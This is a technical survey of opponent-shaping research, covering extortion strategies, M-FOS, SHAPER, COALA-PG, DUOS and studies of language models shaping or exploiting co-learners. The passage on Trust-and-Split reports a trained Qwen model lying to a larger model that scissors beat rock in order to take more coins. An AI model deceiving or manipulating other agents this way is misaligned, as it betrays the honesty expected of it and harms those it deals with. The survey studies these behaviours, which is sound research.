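Mutual defection gives each player −2, so the terms with $k$ are what each player gains over mutual defection. Player 1's gain is $(2-c)/(2c-1)$ times player 2's, whatever player 2 does. At $c = 1$ the strategy is tit-for-tat and the two gains are equal. At $c = 5/7$ player 1 gains three times as much as player 2.

Player 2 still does best by cooperating every time. It then scores −1.57 a round and player 1 scores −0.71, whereas both score −2 if player 2 always defects. Player 1 can lower $c$ almost to one half, which brings its own score close to −0.5 and player 2's close to −2. If $c$ falls below one half, player 2 does better by defecting.

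Press and Dyson proved the general result for any prisoner's dilemma payoffs. They call these strategies zero-determinant because they work by making a certain determinant zero. Their example uses the other common set of payoffs, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. A player who cooperates with probabilities 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0 after CC, CD, DC and DD also gains three times as much as its opponent, measured from the mutual-defection payoff. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the player scores 3.73 and the opponent 1.91.

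They also simulated an opponent that climbs the gradient of its own score, like a naive learner. They set the extortion factor to 5 and tried ten ways of weighting the opponent's gradient. The opponent ended up cooperating fully in all ten, scoring 1.59 points a round while the extortioner scored 3.94.

Extortion has two weaknesses. An opponent that realises the extortioner might change its strategy can refuse to cooperate until it gets better terms, though both players score lower in the meantime. Two extortioners also do badly against each other. In the simple version above, neither resumes cooperating after a defection, so they end at −2 each. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) adds that any advantage from recognising one's opponents would be short-lived in an evolving population, because the opponents would evolve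 to counter it.

People may be easier to extort than this suggests. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer strategies. When the games were long enough and the subjects knew they faced a computer, extortion earned more than a generous strategy, and more than half of the extortioners ended with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation gives.

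### One run against a naive learner

A trained M-FOS agent begins a run with tit-for-tat, which teaches the naive learner to cooperate. Once the learner is cooperative enough, the agent alternates between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. An episode of defection moves the learner's policy towards defecting, but a single gradient step isn't enough to make it defect fully. In the next extortion-like episode, cooperation again brings the learner more reward than defection, so its policy moves back. The learner oscillates and never arrives at a good reply to either policy.

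Over the run, M-FOS averaged −0.51 a round and the naive learner −2.14. Because each player's payoff is the sum of separate effects from the two players' actions, these averages imply that M-FOS cooperated about 40% of the time and the naive learner about 95%. The naive learner would have done better by always defecting, which never scores less than −2. Extortion alone can't push a well-adapted opponent below that level, so part of M-FOS's gain comes from the naive learner's slowness to adapt.

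To remove the lag, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against an opponent that is given M-FOS's next policy and takes a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply before the episode starts. M-FOS scored −0.71 a round against it, the same as the extortioner with $c = 5/7$ gets from a fully cooperative opponent. A plot of the possible payoffs showed the near-straight line, tilted in M-FOS's favour, typical of extortion. They describe M-FOS as the first learning algorithm to discover the strategy.

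### Results against other learners

The other opponents were LOLA and M-MAML, a version of Meta-MAPG that uses exact gradients to learn a starting policy for 100 updates. The table shows average rewards per round in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with M-FOS's first:

| Opponent | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with the genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.745, −1.69 |
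| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |

The paper's main results use whichever optimiser did better against each opponent, so the −0.51 against naive learners and the −0.73 against LOLA come from different training methods. With PPO, the match against LOLA was about even. *Meta-Value Learning* (Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville, 2023) also reports an even match, with each side scoring −1.02. The genetic algorithm's result shows that a shaper can exploit a LOLA agent, which second-order LOLA had failed to do. It is weaker evidence that a shaper will usually learn to do so.

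In iterated matching pennies, M-FOS won 0.20 a round from a naive learner and 0.19 from LOLA. It kept pulling the opponent's policy into exploitable positions, much as in the $xy$ example. LOLA won only 0.02 from the naive learner, because it settled towards 50/50 play. The paper's figures for M-MAML in this game are unusable because, as Cooijmans and colleagues point out, Lu's team treated the two roles as interchangeable, although one player wants the coins to match and the other doesn't.

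In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, it loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 100. LOLA goes straight with high probability after one update against most random policies. This works against most learners, because they learn to swerve. But when two LOLA agents played each other, they averaged −85.96 a round. The two payoffs sum to zero in every outcome except a crash, so the pair must have crashed in about 86% of rounds.

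The size of this failure seems to depend on the implementation. Cooijmans and colleagues measured −1.64 for a pair of LOLA agents with the same learning rule, which corresponds to a crash in fewer than 2% of rounds, though this was still the worst result of any pair in their table.

Chicken also shows the value of committing first. M-FOS lost to LOLA, −0.94 to 0.87, because it started each run with a random policy and LOLA was already going straight after one update. When M-FOS could also learn its opening policy, it won 0.5 to −1.5.

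### When both players are shapers

The meta-game is stationary only while the opponent's learning rule is fixed. If both players use M-FOS, each player's learning rule is a meta-policy that changes during training. M-FOS avoids LOLA's infinite regress, where each learner would have to differentiate through the other's differentiation. But the two agents are independent learners in the meta-game, with the usual instability and dependence on the starting point.

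Lu and colleagues deal with this through a training schedule. With probability $\lambda$ the agent meets a naive learner, and otherwise it meets another M-FOS agent. They lower $\lambda$ from 1 to 0 during training, slowly enough for the agents to stay close to optimal play against the current mix of opponents. They call the final stage meta-self-play. The idea comes from the tracing procedure, a game theory method for choosing among equilibria that starts every player from the same expectation about the others.

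Two agents trained this way scored −1.01 each in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, close to full cooperation, and their final policies were largely tit-for-tat. Practice against naive learners had probably already taught both agents to answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Each therefore does better by cooperating with the other, which is not true for two untrained networks. The schedule requires one designer to train both agents, so the result doesn't cover two shapers trained separately.

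An M-FOS agent can also jump to any policy between episodes, whereas an ordinary learner moves in small steps. Cooijmans and colleagues object that it has therefore learned to act with awareness of the opponent's learning, but hasn't learned to learn. Their alternative, MeVa, keeps the small steps. Write $x$ for both players' policies and $f(x)$ for their returns. MeVa trains a network to estimate the meta-value,

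$$V(x) = f(x) + \gamma\, V(x'), \qquad x' = x + \alpha \nabla V(x),$$

where $\nabla$ takes each player's gradient of its own value with respect to its own policy. Each player climbs the value of where learning is heading, and the prediction assumes that both players do so. This makes it consistent in the same sense as COLA, and it looks many steps ahead.

MeVa did about as well as M-FOS against a naive learner, scoring −0.55 to the learner's −2.00. LOLA slightly exploited MeVa, scoring −1.03 to MeVa's −1.15. In a two-parameter game with one good and one bad equilibrium, MeVa reached the good one from every starting point tested once $\gamma$ exceeded 0.9, while LOLA only slightly enlarged the set of starting points that led there. But MeVa's value network takes the policies' weights as input, which is impractical for large policy networks.

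### From two networks to one

Large networks are a problem for M-FOS too, because a meta-policy can't easily read and write all their weights. For the Coin Game, Lu and colleagues used two recurrent networks. One plays the game, and its memory resets after each episode. The other processes the games from the last episode and produces a short vector, which the playing network receives as an extra input throughout the next episode. The meta-game lasted 16 episodes of 16 steps each.

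When M-FOS played a PPO learner, M-FOS scored 44.26 and the PPO learner scored −24.62. During the run, the PPO learner increasingly took coins of its own colour. Two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each, and two PPO learners scored 4.25 each. M-FOS gained by exploiting the PPO learner, but their combined score was less than half that of two M-FOS agents. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* later found that the way M-FOS handles the opponent's batch of parallel games biases its policy gradient.

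A simpler design appeared at the same time. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, have the shaper keep one fixed policy while its opponent makes 50 updates, then adjust that policy to raise the total return. They either differentiate through the whole run or use evolution strategies. This second approach makes $N$ copies of the weights $\theta$, adds random noise $\sigma\epsilon_p$ to copy $p$, plays a complete run with each copy, and estimates the gradient from the total returns $R_p$:

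$$\nabla_\theta \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma} \sum_{p=1}^{N} \epsilon_p R_p.$$

The weights move towards the noise that went with high returns. In 12 two-player matrix games, the Good Shepherd matched the best alternative in 11 and did clearly better in the prisoner's dilemma.

Balaguer and colleagues also tried their method on people. Four participants decided how much of their money to put into a shared pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6, and the trained agent divided the pool with the goal of maximizing the group's total earnings. The agent had learned with simulated participants, but it still did better than standard rules such as equal shares when tested with 236 groups of human players over ten rounds. Many people dropped out, and the analysis excludes the 39% of responses that were replaced with random moves.

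A fixed policy can extort a learner, but it can't adapt as the learner changes, so it gains nothing in matching pennies. Akbir Khan, Timon Willi and colleagues combined the two designs in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. Their agent, SHAPER, is a single recurrent network that keeps its memory between episodes and resets it only when a new opponent arrives. Its memory of the current episode lets it reciprocate, and its memory of earlier episodes lets it track how the opponent is learning. The researchers trained its weights with evolution strategies to maximize total return over the run.

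The table gives the shaper's score and then the naive opponent's, per round in the first two games and per episode in the others:

| Game | SHAPER | M-FOS | Good Shepherd | Two naive learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | −0.1, −2.8 | −0.6, −2.3 | −1.0, −1.3 | −2.0, −2.0 |
| Iterated matching pennies | 0.9, −0.9 | 0.8, −0.8 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Coin Game | 4.63, −3.35 | 3.13, 2.27 | 5.44, −4.17 | 0.47, 0.26 |
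| Prisoner's dilemma on a grid | 22.44, 21.49 | 15.49, 23.88 | 16.16, 24.35 | 5.56, 5.56 |
| Matching pennies on a grid | 0.14, −0.14 | 0.11, −0.11 | 0.00, 0.00 | −0.10, 0.10 |

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER's scores imply that its opponent cooperated in almost every round while SHAPER cooperated in about one in ten. No fixed extortion policy could keep a well-adapted opponent cooperating for so little in return, because cooperating benefits the opponent only if the extortioner reciprocates more than half the time.

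The results were very different in the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, where two agents with a limited view move around an 8-by-8 grid and collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When one hits the other with a beam, they play a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent's mix of coins sets its chance of cooperating. In the first 20 episodes, SHAPER picked up almost all the coins, especially the defect coins. Its opponent was left with mostly cooperate coins, was rewarded for using them, and learned to prefer them. Both players then earned about four times as much as two naive learners. M-FOS and the Good Shepherd also improved on naive learning, though their opponents earned more than they did. The M-FOS scores on the grids come from evolution strategies. With PPO, M-FOS scored only 7.42 in the grid dilemma.

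### What the Coin Game was measuring

The Good Shepherd has no memory, yet it did slightly better than SHAPER in the Coin Game. Khan and colleagues found that a memoryless player can retaliate because the board often shows who has been defecting. The grid is only 3 by 3, and a new coin can appear on top of the players. If both players and a coin are on the same square, the players have almost certainly just gone for the same coin, so one of them was taking the other's colour.

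They found a second flaw: late in training, a skilled shaper could grab all the coins before a new opponent had learned to reach any. The opponent had nothing to learn from, yet the scores looked like those of successful shaping. Showing each player the grid centred on itself helped new opponents learn. The same flaw may also affect M-FOS's score of 44.26 in the original game, although M-FOS's opponent did learn to take more of its own coins.

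Other tests showed when it helps SHAPER to remember earlier episodes. In one, the opponent stopped learning after two episodes, so the best response was to stop shaping and exploit its frozen policy. SHAPER scored −0.8 with its full memory and −1.25 when its memory was wiped between episodes. In matching pennies with two rounds per episode, wiping the memory cut its reward from 0.5 to 0. With 100 rounds, wiping it made no difference, because a long episode gives enough information to work out the opponent's current policy.

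SHAPER trained only against naive learners, and results were more mixed when separately trained shapers played each other. In the grid dilemma, two SHAPER agents scored 16.48 each, but SHAPER scored 7.32 against M-FOS, which scored 5.08. Two Good Shepherd agents scored zero. Training SHAPER also took a lot of compute, with each run in the grid games lasting about five days on eight GPUs for a network of around 22,000 weights.

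### More than two players

*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi et al., 2023) tested SHAPER in four matrix games with three to five players. One SHAPER agent among naive learners usually raised the group's total reward more than LOLA did. With three players, it exploited the others in every game. Its advantage shrank with more players, and neither method then reliably beat naive learning.

Adding more shapers didn't always raise the group's total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total was highest when about a third of the players were shapers, and a majority of shapers lowered it because they exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily. In Snowdrift, where one person has to clear a road that everyone uses, extra shapers raised the total by making it easier to push that job onto a naive learner.

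The stag hunt and the tragedy of the commons require several players to cooperate at once. Two shapers achieved this in groups of three, with one cooperating and the other defecting, but Souly and colleagues saw no such success in larger groups. Coordination may have been easier than it would be in practice, because the shapers in each group evolved together and never met shapers from other groups.

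### How much experience shaping needs

*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), by Fung, Wan, Willi, Lu and colleagues, gives the first bounds on how much experience a shaper needs. Their version of M-FOS, R-FOS, divides all possible policies into a grid and keeps a table with a value for every pair of meta-state and meta-action. It explores by assuming that any pair it has rarely tried gives the highest possible reward.

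The table grows extremely fast. For $n$ players, $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and a grid spacing of $\lambda$, the number of meta-states can reach

$$\Big(\frac{2\sqrt{n|S||A|}}{\lambda} + 1\Big)^{n|S||A|}.$$

One-shot matching pennies has one state and two actions. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the formula gives 2.8 million meta-states, and the table needs about 2.4 billion entries, which was more than the researchers could store. The iterated prisoner's dilemma has five states and two actions, which gives about $10^{39}$ meta-states.

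If the meta-state is a record of past moves instead, the bound on the number of samples contains the factor $(|S||A|)^{2nh}$, where $h$ is the length of the record. In matching pennies this is $16^h$, so each extra round in the record multiplies the bound by 16. Fung and colleagues tested this with a reduced version in which the shaper saw only the last two, three or four rounds and chose heads or tails. They report that learning times scaled as predicted.

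The learned policy is guaranteed, with high probability, to come close to the best one, apart from a constant error that depends on the grid. This assumes that the meta-game's rewards and transitions change smoothly as the policies change. The guarantee also gives an upper bound on the data needed by a method that tries everything in its table. M-FOS found good strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with a small neural network, so the bound overstates how much data shaping needs there. The proofs cover only naive opponents, and meta-self-play remains future work.

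## Sequence models, language models and learned update rules, 2024 to 2026

SHAPER replaced M-FOS's two networks with one that retains memory across many episodes, but training it with evolution strategies took days on eight GPUs. Policy gradients usually need fewer games than evolution strategies. In the 2024 paper *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Alexander Meulemans, Seijin Kobayashi and colleagues, most of them at Google, derived an unbiased policy gradient for agents with this kind of memory. They call it COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients).

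### Credit for what the opponent learns

A naive opponent usually plays a batch of $B$ games in parallel and then makes one update from all of them. A single move by the shaper in one game changes that update by an amount proportional to $1/B$. But the updated opponent then plays in all $B$ games, so the shaper benefits from the change $B$ times.

An ordinary policy gradient misses most of this, because it credits a move only with later rewards from the same game. COALA-PG's gradient is

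$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{l} \nabla \log \pi(a^b_l \mid h^b_l)\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{l' \in \text{rest of episode}} r^b_{l'} \;+\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b'=1}^{B}\;\sum_{l' \in \text{later episodes}} r^{b'}_{l'}\Big)\Big],$$

where $a^b_l$ is the shaper's move at step $l$ in game $b$, and $h^b_l$ is everything it has seen in that game, including earlier episodes. Within the current episode, a move gets credit only for rewards in its own game. For later episodes, it gets credit for the average reward over all the games.

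Suppose one move in a batch of 16 parallel games changes the opponent's update enough to earn the shaper 0.1 more points in each game later on. COALA-PG adds up these gains and credits the move with 1.6 points, while the ordinary estimator averages them and credits it with 0.1. Both give the current episode the same weight, so the ordinary estimator undervalues shaping by a factor of 16, and the agent learns to favor immediate rewards.

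M-FOS also puts too much weight on the current episode, according to Meulemans and colleagues. Their gradient has no second derivatives. The shaper doesn't need access to the opponent's weights, rewards or learning rule, but its opponents must keep learning while it trains.

### How extortion turns into cooperation

Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS agents cooperate with each other if they first practise against naive learners, but didn't fully explain why. Meulemans and colleagues studied this question with memory-one policies and exact gradients in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD). Their payoffs are each 2 higher than those used earlier, so mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0.

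They first trained a learning-aware agent against naive learners. It learned to extort them, as M-FOS had, even when it started out always defecting.

When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative. The extortion strategy from the last section shows why. A player with $c = 5/7$ cooperates with probability 5/7 after its opponent cooperates, and never after a defection. At a discount of 0.96, cooperating once loses the opponent 1 point but gains it an expected $2 \times 0.96 \times 5/7 = 1.37$ in the next round. The best reply to an extortioner is therefore to cooperate more, even for another extortioner, so training moves both players away from extortion.

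In the third experiment, they trained a group of naive and learning-aware agents, all playing each other. Playing naive learners gave the learning-aware agents a reason to stop defecting, and playing each other gave them a reason not to settle for extortion, so cooperation emerged. A group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection because none of them saw an opponent learn during play, so none discovered that its own behaviour could change an opponent's policy.

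The same reasoning explains why LOLA learners cooperate with each other even though each tries to shape the other. Each LOLA agent models the other as a naive learner that starts from the other's current weights. With few look-ahead steps, this learner still plays much like the actual LOLA agent, so the gradient contains both pressures. With many steps, it drifts far from where it started, and only the pressure to extort remains.

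The experiments fit this account. Two LOLA agents cooperated when they used few look-ahead steps, but both earned low rewards when they used many. Meulemans and colleagues then froze a policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps and trained a new naive learner against it. The policy extorted the learner, so the low rewards had come from the two agents trying to extort each other, not from plain defection.

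These results used exact derivatives. To test COALA-PG itself, the researchers used sampled games to train Hawk, a recurrent network whose computation grows linearly with the length of its history. The learning-aware agents had to work out from the moves whom they were facing. Against naive learners, COALA-PG agents kept defection low early on and exploited the learners' cooperation towards the end, while M-FOS agents defected from the start. In a mixed group, COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other. With the same network but M-FOS's update rule, the whole group ended up defecting.

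CleanUp-lite was a harder test in which two players eat apples that grow faster when a nearby river is clean. Cleaning takes time, so each player wants the other to do it, and either can "zap" the other to freeze it for a while. COALA-PG agents taught naive learners to zap less and do more of the cleaning, but the naive learners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained with the other methods. Two COALA-PG agents divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less than two agents trained with M-FOS or an ordinary policy gradient.

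### Memory in place of a naive learner

COALA-PG still needs a designer to decide which agents are naive and which are learning-aware. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue that this split is unnecessary. A network with memory can adapt to its opponent within one game through in-context learning, changing its behaviour in response to how the opponent plays while its weights stay fixed. An agent that adapts this way can be extorted, just like a naive learner that updates its weights.

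Each of their agents played 100-round IPD games, half against another learning agent and half against a random memory-one player whose five cooperation probabilities were uniformly distributed. No agent knew in advance which kind of opponent it had. Since only about one random player in nine reciprocates strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile, the agents had to look for signs of reciprocity and defect when they found none.

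Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One was A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm that treats the other agent as part of the environment. The other, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the next move, observation and reward. The agent uses this model to imagine the next 15 rounds after each possible move, and then shifts its policy towards the better move:

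$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto p(a \mid h)\, e^{\beta \hat Q(h,a)}.$$

Here $p$ is the model's prediction of the agent's own next move, $\hat Q$ is the average return in the imagined rounds, and $\beta$ sets how strongly $\hat Q$ changes the policy. After each of 30 phases, the network trains again from scratch on all games played so far, so its next predictions include the improved behaviour.

Both methods, run with 10 random seeds each, reached cooperation without second derivatives or a model of how the opponent learns. The researchers then removed one part of the setup at a time. When they gave the agents the random player's probabilities, or a signal that the opponent was another learner, training ended in mutual defection. An agent that already knows its opponent has no need to adapt during the game, so the opponent can't influence it by cooperating. Training also ended in defection when the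 agents played only each other.

Four experiments tested the proposed chain of causes one link at a time:

1. A PPI agent trained only against random memory-one players learned to identify a fixed strategy during the game and switch to the best reply.
2. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, earning about 0.9 a round with PPI. With A2C in both roles, the new agent earned about 1.25, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation.
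3. Two extortioners from the second experiment then trained against each other. Each made the other more cooperative within a game, and the weight updates reinforced the change from game to game.
4. The mixed population put all of this together. Early in its training, the agents tried to extort each other in the opening rounds and cooperated more later in the game.

The A2C version of the third experiment was less reliable, as its agents moved towards cooperation at first but later fell back into defection in some seeds. The researchers tuned A2C's settings separately for each experiment. They tested only the IPD, using small networks with 128 memory units. They suggest that the result may carry over to large language models, which already adapt in context and were trained on varied behaviour, but they did not test this.

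If an opponent adapts by forming beliefs about the other player, a shaper can also target those beliefs. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* does this by differentiating through the opponent's beliefs. It improved behaviour in small mixed-motive games, but in games with hidden roles its results depended heavily on critic accuracy and gradient scale.

### Language models exploiting learners

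Language models have already learned much human behaviour before co-learning begins, so they might avoid the usual outcome of mutual defection. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), the first study of opponent shaping between language models, suggests they can also be shaped very effectively. The study trained pairs of 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models on repeated two-action games. Each model chose an action by producing one token, such as "C" or "D".

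Their method, ShapeLLM, follows SHAPER's design. In each trial, the two models play five episodes of 20 rounds, in five parallel copies of the game. The opponent updates its weights with PPO after every episode, while the shaper updates only after the whole trial, to raise its total reward. Transformers have no recurrent memory to carry between episodes, so the shaper's prompt contains the last round's moves and a running count of each outcome, such as how often both models have cooperated.

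The table gives average rewards per round after training:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The shaper scored 3.96 in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), more than any fixed extortion strategy could earn. Judging by the scores, the opponent cooperated and the shaper defected in almost every round. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further.

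The opponent could have guaranteed itself 1 per round by always defecting. It may have stayed at 0.10 because a model that has nearly stopped defecting gets little evidence that defecting would increase its reward.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the opponent's starting point mattered by choosing action labels that made its initial chance of cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25%. The shaper earned at least 3.95 in all three cases. In a control experiment, giving an ordinary learner a summary of the episode's earlier moves didn't produce shaping on its own.

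Shaping helped both players when their interests were closer. In the stag hunt, 90% of naive pairs settled on hare, while every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stag. The researchers also changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest payoff. The opponent kept its ordinary payoffs and still learned to cooperate, earning 2.86 a round instead of 1.00. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs would not have worked, because the shaper would then cooperate whatever the opponent did, and the opponent would do best by defecting.

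Each shaper played its final test games against the opponent it had trained with, so the scores don't show how it would do against a new one. The models were small, could not communicate with each other, and chose between two labelled actions.

### Training language models to reciprocate

Dereck Piche, Mohammed Muqeeth and colleagues wanted language models that cooperate without being easy to exploit. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, they first used ordinary reinforcement learning to train several open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves. They called the actions in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) A and B so that the models couldn't simply recall the game. Every model started out earning more than a pair of defectors would, but then drifted into defection.

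Their other two games are about dividing things. In Trust-and-Split, two players share 10 coins. Each privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players each send one message and then propose how many coins to take. If the proposals add up to more than 10, the game divides the coins in proportion to them.

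If both players always ask for all 10 coins, each gets five, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5 over many rounds. If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, the winner gets 100 and the loser 0, for an average of 50. Both do better by being honest and taking turns, but either can gain by asking for everything. The third game, Split No-Comm, has several kinds of items with publicly known values, and the players cannot send messages.

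Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, which rewards actions that help the other player when recent rounds have gone well and penalises them when recent rounds have gone badly. The method needs to know how much better than expected each step was, and critics often work poorly with language models. The researchers instead played $K$ games from the same random starting conditions, with the same hands dealt in each, and compared each game's return with the average of the others:

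$$A_t^{(k)} \approx G_t^{(k)} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m \neq k} G_t^{(m)}.$$

If one game returns 60 from a given step onwards and the others average 45 from the same step, its action at that step gets an advantage of 15. The models also sometimes played stored past versions of themselves. Storing these versions took little memory because training changed only a small set of added weights.

The main model was Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. In Trust-and-Split, its average rewards per round depended on how the researchers had trained each player:

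| Player 1 | Player 2 | Reward of player 1 | Reward of player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of rewards | Sum of rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum of rewards | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Sum of rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Models trained on the sum of rewards cooperated almost perfectly with each other but lost heavily to a greedy model. Advantage Alignment models gave up some of the gains from cooperation but lost far less to the greedy model. They also took somewhat more than their share from unconditional cooperators. In Split No-Comm, two Advantage Alignment models earned 109.8 each when playing one another, compared with 82.5 for two greedy models.

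In a more demanding test, a new Qwen model trained against a frozen opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with low reasoning effort, the learner gained the upper hand after about 50 training steps. It sometimes told the larger model that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result. When the frozen opponent was an Advantage Alignment model, the learner found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

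This shows how fragile a cooperative model can be when someone trains against it. It is weaker evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which are far more capable than GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort and may not fall for such simple lies.

Removing parts of the method showed what each one contributed:

| Version | IPD | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
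| No stored past versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No shared-start comparison | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Stored past versions alone weren't enough to produce cooperation, since the models in the last row trained with them and still became greedy. Weis and colleagues' agents did learn to cooperate from a varied pool, but that pool included random players, some of which rewarded cooperation, whereas a greedy learner's past versions are mostly greedy.

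Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play. All three runs with Olmo3, a different 7-billion-parameter model trained with Qwen's settings, broke down after roughly 400 steps, producing malformed text. Training needs the other player's rewards, though the finished model doesn't. All the games had two players, and the models' behaviour depended on the output format requested in the prompt.

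### What language models do with memory alone

*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that a longer memory made at least one language model less cooperative. The study varied how many past rounds of a repeated social dilemma each model was shown, without letting it reason before acting. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99% of rounds when it was shown one past round, but in only 25% when it was shown 80. Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion) cooperated almost every time, however many rounds they were shown.

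These models didn't train on the games, so the results don't contradict Weis and colleagues, whose agents learned how to use their memory. The results do show that a pretrained model's in-context behaviour needn't favour cooperation. A model that cooperates whatever the other player does is also a concern, because a learner can exploit it.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) assumes that a model updates its beliefs about the opponent in a Bayesian way and eventually learns to play nearly the best reply to those beliefs. It proves that, under these conditions, the actual play in an infinitely repeated game settles into a Nash equilibrium without any training. Convergence to an equilibrium is a weak guarantee in the IPD, because mutual defection is an equilibrium too.

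### Learning the update rule

LOLA and similar methods use an update rule that researchers derived by hand. M-FOS, SHAPER and COALA-PG learn how to adapt, but their way of adapting is implicit in a large network. A middle course is to learn the update rule itself. In single-agent learning, DiscoRL discovered a rule that outperformed the best hand-designed ones. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues extended the idea to general-sum games with DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping).

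A DUOS agent has two networks. A small policy network plays the game, starting from a random policy against each new opponent. After each match of 20 rounds, a second network, which contains the learned rule, computes how to change the policy. Its inputs are the agent's own payoffs and the agent's record of the match, which covers how often each situation came up, how often the opponent cooperated there, how likely the agent was to cooperate, and what the agent earned. It does not receive the opponent's policy, weights or rewards.

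The rule outputs a change in the log-odds of cooperating in each of the five memory-one situations. A change of +0.5, for example, raises a 50% chance of cooperating to 62%. The policy network then adjusts its weights to match the new values. Each change is between −1 and 1, so the policy needs at least three matches to go from 50% to 95%.

The training loop works as follows:

1. Draw random starting policies and an opponent. Copies of DUOS and naive learners each get 40% of the weight in training, and a near-constant cooperator and a near-constant defector get 10% each.
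2. Play a match. The rule proposes its changes, and training adds random noise to them.
3. Update the agent's policy with the noisy changes, let the opponent learn if it is a learner, and play the next match. Repeat this for 100 matches, which make up one lifetime.
4. Adjust the rule so that noisy changes become more likely if the matches after them went better than usual.

If $y_k$ is the rule's output after match $k$, $\tilde y_k$ is the noisy version and $\eta$ stands for the rule's weights, each match contributes

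$$(G_k - b_k)\,\nabla_\eta \log \mathcal{N}(\tilde y_k;\, y_k, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \sigma = 0.3,$$

where $G_k$ is the weighted value of all the agent's later policies and $b_k$ is the average of $G_k$ over three other lifetimes with the same starting policies. Suppose the rule proposes a change of 0.4, the noise makes it 0.6, and the rest of the lifetime goes better than the other three. The update then moves the rule's output towards 0.6 in similar situations.

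This estimate doesn't differentiate through the games, the opponent's learning or the agent's own policy updates. This avoids the exploding gradients that kept Meta-MAPG's chains of updates short, but it needs many simulated games. The first stage of training alone used about 410,000 lifetimes for each game's rule.

In a second stage, which borrowed from PSRO, Lee and colleagues ran six rounds, each time training an opponent to exploit the current rule and adding it to the training mixture. This cut the rule's exploitability in matching pennies from 0.376 to 0.144. In the IPD, the reduction from 0.106 to 0.078 was within the margin of error.

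### One rule, two behaviours

DUOS exploits naive learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. At the start of a lifetime, both players cooperate about half the time. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperates in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. DUOS then earns 4.39 a round, in a version where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and a lone defector gets 5.

To test whether DUOS had merely found a good final strategy, Lee and colleagues had it play its final policy from the first match onward, without updating it, against a fresh naive learner with the same starting point. The learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, and DUOS earned 1.37. Cooperation therefore depended on the whole sequence of policies that DUOS went through. This is good evidence of shaping, which the researchers never specified as a goal for the rule.

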